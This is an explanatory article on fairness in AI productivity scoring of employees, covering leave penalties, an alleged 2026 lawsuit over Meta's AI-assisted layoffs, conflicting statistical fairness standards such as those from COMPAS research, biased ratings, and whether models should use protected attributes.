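Dividing by weeks worked is an easy correction, but an incomplete one. An average over 14 weeks is noisier than one over 26, with a typical error about 36% larger if weeks vary independently, so an adequate developer is more likely to fall below the cutoff by chance. People also hand over projects before going on leave and need time to catch up afterwards, which can lower their output in the weeks they do work. The correction also doesn't help a developer whose disability slows her down while she is at work.

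If women take more leave than men, a score that penalizes leave also penalizes women on average, though by a smaller amount. Suppose that 15% of women and 5% of men take long leave during a review period, and that the model flags 60% of the adequate performers who took leave and 10% of the others. It would flag 17.5% of the adequate women and 12.5% of the adequate men. Men who took parental leave would fare as badly as women who did. An employer who compared only women with men would see a gap of five percentage points and miss the underlying fifty-point gap between people who took leave and people who didn't.

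### The lawsuit against Meta

In July 2026, 26 Meta employees went to court claiming that this kind of penalty was part of the reason they were selected for layoffs. Meta had announced in April that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. According to eDiscovery Today (2026), each of the anonymous plaintiffs had requested leave or a disability accommodation in the previous 24 months.

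The complaint alleges that Meta scored, ranked and selected employees with a "constellation" of internal AI systems. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists them:

- Metamate, an assistant based on a large language model.
- "Second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents.
- Productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and emails.
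- Dashboards of AI token use.
- AI-assisted tools for performance reviews.

eDiscovery Today reports that the dashboards allegedly also sorted people into categories such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled". According to Holland & Hart, the alleged metrics included code commits.

The plaintiffs' central claim is that many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone who is on protected leave or whose output is lower because of a disability. They say Meta neither paused scoring during leave nor adjusted the scores afterwards. One plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score fell because the system counted her time away as a gap instead of excluding it from the measurement period. If that is true, it is the same mistake as dividing 140 commits by 26 weeks.

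Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* that eight of the plaintiffs are women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four are men who took parental leave, and one is a woman who cared for a relative and later took bereavement leave. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that recording such absences as reduced performance disadvantages women more, because they take more of this kind of leave.

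Some of the stories have little to do with scores. One man says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would put him on the layoff list. If so, the manager is the problem, and changing a model's features would not fix it. *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a woman who learned of her layoff two days before giving birth, and a man whose performance rating allegedly fell after he took time off to recover from an injury.

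Meta says the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. In a sworn declaration, HR director Linh Doan stated that business leaders chose whom to lay off using neutral, documented criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. According to Doan, no plaintiff was selected because of leave or disability.

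Even if Doan's declaration is accurate, leave could still have counted against people, though nobody has shown that it did. Past performance ratings are on Meta's own list, and the plaintiffs claim that leave lowered their ratings and that AI tools helped produce those ratings. A person who picks names by rating passes on whatever went into the rating, and may not know what that was. Holland & Hart make a similar point about managers who simply approve a ranking built on flawed inputs.

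On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower bar than showing they were likely to win. The two sides' sworn accounts conflicted sharply, and the plaintiffs had not yet been able to examine Meta's evidence. An emergency order also requires harm that money can't repair later. Orrick held that damages or back pay could make up for lost health insurance, leave and shares, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

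Orrick made a possible exception for four plaintiffs on visas that Meta sponsored, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain by 23 July "how and why" it had selected them.

At the next hearing, on 24 August, Orrick said the evidence so far had not persuaded him that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, and that he would probably not order Meta to preserve their jobs and benefits (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He thought the claims were better suited to arbitration, where the plaintiffs could still ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

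Arbitration is private, so the public may never learn what an audit finds. The plaintiffs, like most US workers, had all signed agreements to arbitrate disputes, according to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026). The lawyer Christine Webber told Reuters that even a worker who proves that a system discriminates can't share the evidence with colleagues. Orrick said a more basic difficulty is that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened".

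The number of plaintiffs is not evidence of bias either. Suppose a tenth of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees had taken leave or asked for an accommodation in the previous two years. If this had no effect on the layoffs, the 8,000 people selected would include about 800 of those employees. Finding 26 of them would be unsurprising whether or not the scores were fair. To show a penalty, an auditor would have to compare layoff rates between people who had taken leave and people who had not, matched for similar jobs and records while at work.

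The allegations concern what Meta measured and over what period. They are not evidence that Meta trained a model on an unrepresentative sample, and the plaintiffs' theory does not require that it did. A formula that counts total commits will give lower scores to people who took leave, even if its training population matches the workforce. Adding more leave-takers to the training data would not help unless the model's inputs also included the number of weeks each person had worked.

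An auditor with access to the records could test the claim by recalculating every score over weeks worked and counting how many people drop off the layoff list. If Meta is right that AI scores played no part, the auditor would first have to establish which records the business leaders used, then test the performance ratings in the same way.

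## What would count as a fair score?

An auditor who compares scores between groups has to decide what should be equal. In an invented company with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, managers rate 200 of the men and 400 of the women as low performers. We assume for now that these ratings are correct. A model trained on them also flags 200 men and 400 women, but not exactly the same people. It flags 60% of the low performers of each sex, or 120 men and 240 women. The other 80 men and 160 women it flags are adequate performers.

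The table shows how this model does on four common fairness standards, each of which requires a certain rate to be the same in both groups.

| Standard | Rate to compare | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | flagged people / everyone | 20% | 40% |
| Equal false flag rates | flagged adequate performers / all adequate performers | 10% | 27% |
| Equal detection | flagged low performers / all low performers | 60% | 60% |
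| Equal meaning of a flag | flagged low performers / all flagged people | 60% | 60% |

A woman who does adequate work is 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as a man who does. But among both the men and the women who are flagged, 60% are low performers. The company can cite the equal 60% rates in the table to defend the model against employees who point to the gap in wrongful flags.

### Why the standards conflict

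The employer can't remove this conflict by tuning the model more carefully. For one group, let p be the share of low performers, d the share of them the model detects, and m the share of flags that are right. Among N people, the model makes d × p × N correct flags. For each of those it makes (1 − m)/m wrong ones, which here means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N adequate performers gives

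false flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m)/m × d.

This formula is from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), with simpler symbols. It gives false flag rates of 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 10% for men and 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.6 ≈ 27% for women. If d and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false flag rates must also differ unless the model makes no wrong flags.

Suppose the employer insists on a false flag rate of 10% for women as well. If 60% of the flags on women must still be right, the model can detect only 22.5% of low-performing women and will miss 310 out of 400. If instead it must still detect 60% of low-performing women, 80% of the flags on women will be right, so a flag will be stronger evidence against a woman than against a man. The employer would also need a better model for women, because a stricter cutoff alone would lower detection. Equal flag rates would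 cause errors even with a perfect model. If such a model had to flag 300 men and 300 women, it would flag 100 adequate men and miss 100 low-performing women.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If high-risk scores were equally reliable for both groups and COMPAS detected the same share of reoffenders in each, the formula would give a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS detected a larger share of Black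 reoffenders.

The same conflict arises for scores without a cutoff. Suppose each developer's score is the probability that she is a low performer, and that these probabilities are accurate within each sex. The average score must then be 0.2 for men and 0.4 for women. Let x be the average score of adequate performers and y that of low performers. If both are to be the same for men and women, then

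0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is a perfect model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved more generally, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, that scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of low performers. Meeting the conditions approximately requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof applies to human judges too, so Ruth's employer wouldn't escape the conflict by going back to managers' opinions.

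An employer who does nothing about fairness will often get scores with equal meaning. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* (2018) that this happens when ordinary training produces a model close to the best possible one. In a later version, *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, they proved that the closer the model is to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates the standards of equal error rates and equal flag rates. Cruder models lack even equal meaning, as in the earlier commit example, where a score of about 10 meant an output of 10 in group A and 20 in group B.

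### What biased ratings do to the standards

Suppose instead that the managers were wrong about some of the women. Only 200 women are low performers, the same number as among the men, and managers wrongly gave low ratings to another 200. Because the model learned from those ratings, we assume it flags 60% of each group, or 120 women in each. It also flags the same 160 women as before from those whom managers rated as adequate. In total, it wrongly flags 280 of the 800 adequate women.

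| Rate | Men | Women, judged by the ratings | Women, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| False flag rate | 10% | 27% | 35% |
| Detection | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 30% |

A flag appeared to mean the same thing for women and men, but it is correct only half as often for women. The exact figures depend on which women the model flags, but at least half of those flags must be wrong, because the model flags 400 women and only 200 women are low performers. Only the flag rate avoids this problem, because counting flags doesn't require knowing who deserves one.

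A fair model can even fail the test. Suppose a second model is as accurate for women as for men, so it flags 120 of the 200 women who are real low performers and 80 of the 800 who are adequate. If those 80 are spread evenly among the adequate women, 20 of them are women whom managers wrongly rated low. The model has then flagged 140 of the 400 women rated low, or 35%, compared with 60% for men. To close that gap, the employer would have to flag 100 more of the women rated low. If it picked them at random, about 70 would be adequate performers.

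*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the same problem in software that outlines objects in images, and calls it the "biased ruler effect". When the researchers checked their models against corrupted outlines, a standard accuracy measure misjudged the true gap between groups in every dataset. They warn that closing the observed gap could increase the bias. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) reports that papers on fairness often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

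The COMPAS figures have this weakness too, because police records miss many crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines a scenario in which white defendants actually reoffended as often as Black defendants but the data missed it. Some assumptions about the missing cases would close the gap between the groups on one measure, but closing it on another required a different assumption.

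Equal flag rates are a useful check when an employer has good reason to think that two groups do equally good work, but they don't show that the model flags the right people. An employer could choose 20% of men carefully and 20% of women at random, and the flag rates would still be equal.

### Who defends which standard

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) considers eleven standards and argues that at most one is necessary for fairness, namely that a score should mean the same thing in every group. In its example, people in two rooms flip coins with known odds. With invented numbers, suppose half the coins in room A land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, while in room B half land heads 60% of the time and half 40%. A predictor knows each coin's odds, ignores which room it is in, and predicts heads when the odds are above half. Nobody could predict better. But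 of the coins that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Half the coins in each room land heads, so different base rates don't explain the gap.

In this example, a prediction of heads is also right 90% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Hedden therefore rejects equal meaning as a requirement for flags and defends it only for scores.

A company resembles room B if one group does more work that leaves no record, such as mentoring. The model then has less information about those developers and makes more mistakes about them. Hedden's argument implies that this isn't unfair in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone disagree. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builder could improve that accuracy without making predictions for others unreasonably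 worse. Their view seems to fit productivity scores better, because an employer, unlike someone predicting coin flips, can get better information by recording mentoring.

The case for equal false flag rates is that people who do the same quality of work should face the same risk of a flag. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates are not a measure of any aspect of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view of fairness as giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors in each group. Hellman treats different ratios between the two kinds of error as a warning sign of unfairness, but not proof. Babic and Johnson King also use the ratio of false positives to false negatives, as evidence of whether the employer cares equally about both groups. In the example, the model makes 80 wrong flags and misses 80 low performers among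 men, and both figures are 160 among women. The ratio of the counts is therefore 1 for both sexes, but the ratio of the error *rates* is 0.25 for men and 0.67 for women, so whether the two groups match on this standard depends on whether it uses counts or rates.

Chouldechova thinks equal flag rates suit employment well, because equal proportions across groups may be desirable or legally required there. Hedden notes that many scholars reject this standard, because even a perfect predictor would violate it whenever groups really differ. The objection is weaker for productivity scores, because the evidence that groups differ usually comes from the same managers whose ratings are in doubt.

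Equal meaning has critics as well. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in ordinary hiring, people don't think a lack of equal meaning entails unfair bias. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit, and proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare. Kasy's objection fits the invented company quite well, because equal meaning helps the employer judge how far to trust a flag, while an adequate developer mostly wants to know her chance of getting one.

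### Coaching, promotion and layoffs

The best standard depends partly on what happens to flagged developers. If the company offers them coaching, a wrongly flagged developer loses a few hours, while a missed low performer gets no help. Detecting low performers at the same rate in every group then matters most, provided the flag doesn't stay on anyone's record.

For layoffs, false flags matter much more. Chouldechova shows that if everyone with a flag gets the same penalty, the average difference in penalty between people who don't deserve it is the size of the penalty times the gap in false flag rates. If losing a job costs someone six months' pay, adequate women lose on average

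6 × (0.267 − 0.10) = 1 month's pay

more than adequate men. The model would also be a bad way to choose layoffs if this gap were zero, because 240 of the 600 people it flags do adequate work.

The cutoff should change with the decision too. If a wrong flag costs C and a correct one brings a benefit B, flagging makes sense when the probability of low performance is above

C / (B + C).

With invented values, this threshold is 20% for coaching (cost 1, benefit 4) and 90% for a layoff (cost 9, benefit 1). A single cutoff such as Ruth's 3.0 can't suit both. On Long's view, fairness may also call for a different cutoff for each group if errors harm one group more than another. Whether an employer may do that is partly a legal question.

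For promotion, an employer would normally use the model to find strong performers, so selection is a benefit. Equal detection then means equally deserving men and women have the same chance of selection, which computer scientists call "equal opportunity". But if the employer uses low scores to block promotions, false flags matter more, as they do for layoffs. Either way, an employer who doubts the ratings should also compare how many men and women it promotes.

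### Explanation and appeal

A model that flags people by lottery is useless, but it would satisfy all four standards if men and women had equal shares of low performers. The standards also can't help Ruth if squash-merging affects men and women equally, but an explanation of her score could. If it showed that she got 0.2 points for two commits, she could reply that she made twelve, and the corrected score would be 3.8.

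Some scholars think fairness also depends on how a decision is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses demands for an explanation, a human decision-maker and a chance to challenge the result. Research on software has paid more attention to statistics. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reviewed 45 software-engineering papers and found that 19 treated fairness as a formal, mathematical property.

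Developers' own discussions of fairness have a different emphasis. In *Understanding Fairness in Software Engineering*, Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi (2024) found 136 posts about fairness in software work on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Pay was the most common topic, with 24 posts. The most common type of fairness, with 53 posts, concerned how decisions were made, for example whether a process was consistent or free of bias. Only 25 posts mentioned a protected attribute. Most of the posts were answers to other people's questions, so these figures aren't a count of complaints.

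The same researchers surveyed 108 software practitioners for *It's Giving Major Satisfaction* (2024). Of 20 aspects of fairness, the ability to appeal decisions got the lowest average rating, 3.0 out of 5, while polite treatment got the highest, 4.3. Several other aspects scored 3.1, so appeal may not really be the weakest. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks, and 100 of the respondents were under 40. They didn't ask about scores from a model in either study.

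The best evidence on what people want from an automated decision comes from hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 US job seekers choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human was involved in the decision, about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants. The increase was 16 points for a right to human review after a rejection, 13 for an explanation and 7 for an independent bias audit.

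People did not value appeals more in systems that made more mistakes, which suggests that they want a right of appeal partly for its own sake, not only as a way to correct mistakes. However, the researchers never told them how often appeals succeed, so they may have had very different ideas of what an appeal could fix. Evidence on human involvement is also mixed. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ability to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

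Appeals can also leave out the people who most need them. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged men appeal but only a quarter of the wrongly flagged women do, and all of those appeals succeed. If the original ratings were correct, the false flag rate falls from 10% to 5% for men and from 27% to 20% for women. Adequate women would then be four times as likely as adequate men to end up with a flag, up from 2.7 times. An employer can avoid this by reviewing every flag before acting on it. The reviewer has to look at the work itself, because checking the flag only against the manager's rating will confirm any bias in the rating.

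## Should the model be given protected attributes?

Deleting sex, age and race from the data leaves their proxies behind, so an employer might instead include each developer's group in the model's inputs. This seems to correct the bias in the earlier commit example. Members of group B make fewer, larger commits than members of group A, so a model with a single slope gave them half the score for the same work. With a separate slope for each group (2 for A and 4 for B), a typical member of either group with an output of 20 scores 20.

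But not everyone works like the rest of their group. Suppose a member of group B commits after every small step and makes 10 commits to produce an output of 20. The model multiplies her commits by 4 and gives her a score of 40. A member of group A who saves up his work makes 5 commits for the same output and gets 10. If the employer gives the model commit size instead of group, so that each line earns 0.04 points as before, everyone with this output gets 20.

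| Developer with an output of 20 | Commits | Lines per commit | Score with a slope for each group | Score with commit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of A | 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Member of A who works in the B style | 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Member of B who works in the A style | 10 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Typical member of B | 5 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The scores of 40 and 10 hold only if such people are too rare to affect the slopes. If a tenth of group B worked in the A style, the best slope for the group would fall from 4 to about 3.4, and its typical members would score 17 instead of 20. If half of each group worked in each style, the best slope would be 2.4 for both groups, and knowing someone's group would not make the scores more accurate.

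Here, group membership was only a proxy for a habit that the employer could measure directly. Including group membership helps most when the real cause of the difference isn't measured. In the earlier example, unrecorded mentoring and design made up 30% of group B's output, so a typical B developer with an output of 20 had 14 units of recorded coding. A model given her group can divide 14 by 0.7 and get 20. But it will also give 20 to a colleague in group B who wrote the same amount of code and never mentored anyone.

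### How leaving them out can hurt

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that concern for fairness is no reason to make a prediction less accurate. In their view, the employer should predict as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then address fairness when it uses the predictions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. In their data on college admissions, including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency.

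Both can improve at once because a model blind to group membership can rank people wrongly within a small group. At a company where each commit adds 2 units of output, reviews might add nothing in the large group A, whose members approve whatever they see, while each review adds 1 unit in the small group B. Of two members of group B who want a promotion, one made 5 commits and 10 reviews, for an output of 20, and the other made 6 commits and no reviews, for an output of 12. A blind model learns mostly from group A, so it gives reviews almost no weight and scores the two at about 10 and 12. If the company then reserves a promotion for group B, it goes to the person with the lower output.

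*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which the same features predict opposite outcomes in two groups. Group A has 604 training examples and group B has 600, and this small difference makes the best shared model the one that fits group A. That model misclassifies 33% of group A and 67% of group B. Forcing it to be equally accurate for both groups makes the error 50% in each, whereas training a separate model for each group makes it 33% in each.

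The proxies that remain in a blind model can also be more accurate in some places than in others. *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice* (Matthew, Miller and Tucker, 2024) found that an ad-targeting algorithm profiled more users as African-American, relative to the population, in former slave states because it was better at recognising Black users there from the cultural content they engaged with. The paper concludes that restricting the collection of racial data won't work and that relying on proxies may add biases. A company that guesses its developers' race or sex from their activity might also guess more accurately in one office than in another.

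Some methods for equalising selection rates use the protected attribute in training but don't give it to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested one of these on 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past employers had hired on experience alone. On average, men had 11 years of experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. The method nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted long-haired men with less experience.

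They then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers introduced bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features, such as country and area of interest, predicted gender only weakly (an AUC of 0.59). The method rejected 43 applicants whom the plain model had admitted, including five women. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to close to 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

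Separate thresholds do better because they change the closest decisions first. Admitting someone with a 45% chance of being qualified, rather than rejecting them, raises expected mistakes by 0.10 (0.55 minus 0.45). Admitting someone with a 20% chance raises them by 0.60. An employer who knows each applicant's group can start with the 45% cases, while a model that infers group from hair length will miss some of them. Lipton and colleagues prove that no rule that ignores group membership can be more accurate than separate thresholds at the same selection rates. The proof assumes that the probabilities are right, which is hard to achieve for a group with little data.

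The hair-length problem also has a realistic form. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method can reward applicants in fields that women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise those in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning, including the women who entered them. Women who repair outages at a software company might lose out in the same way.

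Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the argument for inclusion to private companies that may want to discriminate. They conclude from an economic model that regulators should make companies disclose their algorithms but not restrict how they train them. With disclosure, their model predicts less discrimination than if people made all the decisions. This prediction depends on disclosure, which is often missing. For example, the employees who sued Meta had not been able to examine the company's evidence when they asked the court to stop the layoffs.

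### How including them can hurt

All of these arguments are much weaker if the labels are biased. If Ruth's managers take 0.3 points off every woman's rating, a model that is given each developer's sex does the same, while the blind model with weekend commits produced an average gap of only 0.02 points. Including sex makes the model better at predicting the managers' ratings but much less fair.

A model trained on accurate labels can still perpetuate past inequality. Suppose women at a company finished less work for five years because managers gave them the dullest projects, and the company has since corrected this. A model trained on those five years, with sex as a feature, will keep predicting lower output for women. If low scores keep women off the best projects, the old pattern will reappear in next year's data.

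Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, criticises medical diagnostic algorithms that explicitly use race. These algorithms make it harder for some Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. Even if the adjustment reflects a real average difference, as the designers might argue, it is also applied to individual patients who may not differ in that way.

Small groups cause a more practical problem. Two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic categories and two disability categories make 60 combinations. With 2,000 reviews, each combination would have an average of 33. Only 400 of the reviews at Ruth's company are of women, so the 30 combinations for women would average about 13 each, and some would have none. The employer can combine categories, but it must then decide whether a 58-year-old Black woman should share a model with other women, other Black developers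 or other people over 50.

The company also has to know who belongs to which group. With separate slopes, a wrong entry in the personnel file halves a typical B developer's score or doubles a typical A developer's. A developer who hasn't told her employer about a disability must either disclose it or be scored with the formula for developers without one. Someone who is neither a man nor a woman may have no formula, or one fitted to data from two or three colleagues. If developers report their own group, anyone in group A can double their score by claiming to be in group B.

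### Does an accurate generalisation wrong anyone?

The member of group A who worked in the B style got 10 points for an output of 20, because most people in his group work differently. The model's slope for his group was accurate on average. Philosophers disagree about whether scoring him by such a generalisation wrongs him, and if so, why.

Economists usually divide discrimination into taste-based discrimination, where an employer dislikes a group, and statistical discrimination, where an employer uses group averages as evidence about individuals. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that employers' beliefs about these averages may be wrong. A model trained on unfair ratings has the same problem, because its estimate of women's average productivity partly reflects the managers' unfairness. Arguments that defend accurate generalisations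 therefore don't apply to it.

A common objection to accurate generalisations is that people have a right to be treated as individuals. But every score generalises. Ruth's formula scores her commits by what commits meant in 2,000 reviews of other people's work, and would do so even if nobody had recorded a protected attribute. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended generalisations on similar grounds. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, the philosopher who doubted that scores must have equal meaning, has argued that treating someone as an individual may only require using all the relevant information about them. On that reading, this can include accurate information about their group.

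Benjamin Eidelson, another legal philosopher, takes the more demanding view that respecting someone as an individual means giving proper weight to how her own choices have shaped her life. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, quote him as saying that, in a society marked by racial bias, such respect will often require attending to race, because race affects what someone's record shows about her. The same could apply to sex. At Google, where engineers tended to choose men as reviewers, 160 completed reviews by a woman may show more initiative than 160 by a man whose colleagues send him code every day.

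Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans people depends on its social meaning, including how society has treated the group before. The employer's intentions don't settle the matter. A lower slope for women could therefore be wrong even if it were perfectly accurate, while a lower slope for people who use a particular text editor would not demean them.

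Critics of this view, including Lippert-Rasmussen, argue that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. One of their best examples is discrimination that nobody sees. A weight in a scoring model may never express anything to anyone, but it can still lead to a woman losing her job. Hellman's defenders can answer that an act can be demeaning even if its victim never learns of it. This is a fair reply, but the harm view seems to explain more simply why a developer who is dismissed because of the model's score has more to complain about than one who is sent on a coaching course.

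The two views may lead to different conclusions about corrections that favour a group. Suppose a company raises women's scores because they do more unrecorded mentoring. On the harm view, the company should consider who gains and who loses, including the men who mentor and get no credit. On Hellman's view, it matters whether the correction recognises women's work or suggests that women need help. Recording the mentoring would give credit to the men who do it too, without suggesting that women need help.

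An employer that adds a neutral feature because it will help one group can raise a milder version of this dispute. Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* considers whether universities may choose admission criteria for that reason. Commit size is easier to justify than most such features because it also makes the score more accurate for people in both groups.

### Using attributes in training but not in scoring

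An employer can keep records of sex, age and race without giving them to the model, and use them only to compare results between groups. This kind of audit is the most cautious use of protected attributes. It doesn't change anybody's score, but without the records the employer can't calculate a false flag rate for women.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, include the attribute when fitting the model so that the other features don't act as proxies for it. When scoring people, they enter the attribute's average value for everyone. Unlike the method that favoured long hair, this one isn't designed to equalise selection rates.

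The method works well on the weekend-commits example. A model fitted with sex included attributes the managers' whole 0.3-point penalty to sex. Because 20% of the reviews are of women, the model then scores everyone as if they were 20% female, which takes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points off each score. Everyone in this table does work that deserves a 3.0, so everyone scores 2.94.

| Developer | Sex in training and scoring | Sex left out | Sex in training only |
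|---|---|---|---|
| Man who commits at weekends | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Man who doesn't | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| Woman who commits at weekends | 2.70 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Woman who doesn't | 2.70 | 2.90 | 2.94 |

Only the last column gives equal work equal scores. They are all slightly too low, but the ranking is right.

Yang and Dobbie apply the same idea to 100 invented defendants, half of them Black, in a model that predicts who will miss a court date. They compare it with three alternatives, including one that fits the model to white defendants only and then uses it for everyone.

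| Use of race | Added risk for a criminal record, in percentage points | Average predicted risk, white defendants | Average predicted risk, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and scoring | 54.1 | 20% | 80% |
| Left out | 70.7 | 32% | 67% |
| In training only | 54.1 | 37% | 64% |
| White defendants only in training | 66.6 | 20% | 53% |

When the model is trained without race, it adds 16.6 points to the effect of a criminal record, because in this example Black defendants more often have one. Including race in training removes those extra points. A 27-point gap remains between the groups because their records differ. If discriminatory policing produced some of those records, the method doesn't correct for that.

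Yang and Dobbie also consider removing every feature that correlates with race, but reject this because hardly any features would be left. Developer data would have much the same problem with sex and age.

Pope and Sydnor's method removes the effect of sex whether that effect reflects bias or a real contribution, which is a serious weakness for productivity scores. Suppose the managers are fair, and women do mentoring worth 0.3 points that no feature records. The fitted weight for sex is now +0.3. Entering the average value gives everyone 0.06 points, so each woman gets 0.24 points less than her work deserves. The method also keeps a single weight for each feature, so it wouldn't correct the scores in the commit example, where the groups need different slopes.

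Training only on white defendants has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Yang and Dobbie suggest it when the data are more trustworthy for one group, for instance because police bias has distorted the other group's records. A company could similarly train on men's reviews alone if it believed that managers rated only women unfairly. But the model would then give inaccurate scores to women whose features differ from those of men who do equal work, as it did to group B when trained on group A alone.

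An employer therefore has to know why the groups differ before choosing a method. Using sex only during training is a good choice if the ratings are biased and the features are sound. If the ratings are sound but the features miss some of the work, it is a bad choice, and the employer should look for a better feature.

### Separate models only where every group gains

In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017), Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues propose training a separate model for each group where this is legal and ethical. For groups with little data, they use transfer learning, which lets a model also learn from other groups' examples. According to Ustun and colleagues, the paper's own experiments show that a small group can still end up worse off.

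Ustun and colleagues therefore use separate models only if they meet two conditions for every group:

- The group's own model is at least as accurate for its members as one shared model would be.
- It is also at least as accurate for them as any other group's model.

Both conditions concern accuracy on people outside the training data. The procedure starts with one shared model and tries splitting it by each attribute, such as sex or age. It keeps the split least likely to break either condition, then tries to split the resulting groups again. For example, young and old men might end up with separate models while all women share one. Finally, the procedure checks the results on held-out data and discards splits that seem to leave some group worse off.

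The check compares two models by counting the people each one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the company tests both models on 100 women whose data it kept out of training. For 12 of them, only the women's model is right, and for 5, only the shared model is. The women's model is therefore seven percentage points more accurate on this sample. But if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 14% of the time, so the company can't be confident that women gain from having their own model.

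Proving it in advance takes far more data. Ustun and colleagues show that both conditions hold, except with a small probability δ, if each group has at least

(64 ln H + 4 ln(2G² / δ)) / ε²

training examples. H is the number of candidate models, G is the number of groups, and ε is the group's smallest advantage in accuracy on the training data. With 100 candidate models, four groups, δ = 5% and an advantage of ten percentage points, this comes to about 32,000 developers per group. The formula covers the worst case, and much smaller samples will often do. Still, few employers could rely on it.

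The two conditions also fit employment poorly. They assume that people prefer the more accurate model, which is reasonable for a patient who wants the right diagnosis. A developer whose pay depends on a score would usually prefer the model that gives a higher score. With separate slopes for groups A and B, both conditions can hold even if everyone in group A would prefer group B's model. Ustun and colleagues designed their rule for areas like medicine and consider equal treatment or equal results across groups the right standard for hiring.

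*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) doesn't use recorded attributes. It trains several models together with a classifier that uses each person's features to assign them to one of the models. It measures how often the assigned model does at least as well as the shared model and all the others. This could benefit developers, because a classifier given commit size might send everyone who works in the B style to the same model, whichever group they belong to. Employees wouldn't have to disclose their attributes for the method to work, but the employer would still need them to find out whether, say, older developers do worse under the new system.

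### Do the attributes improve predictions?

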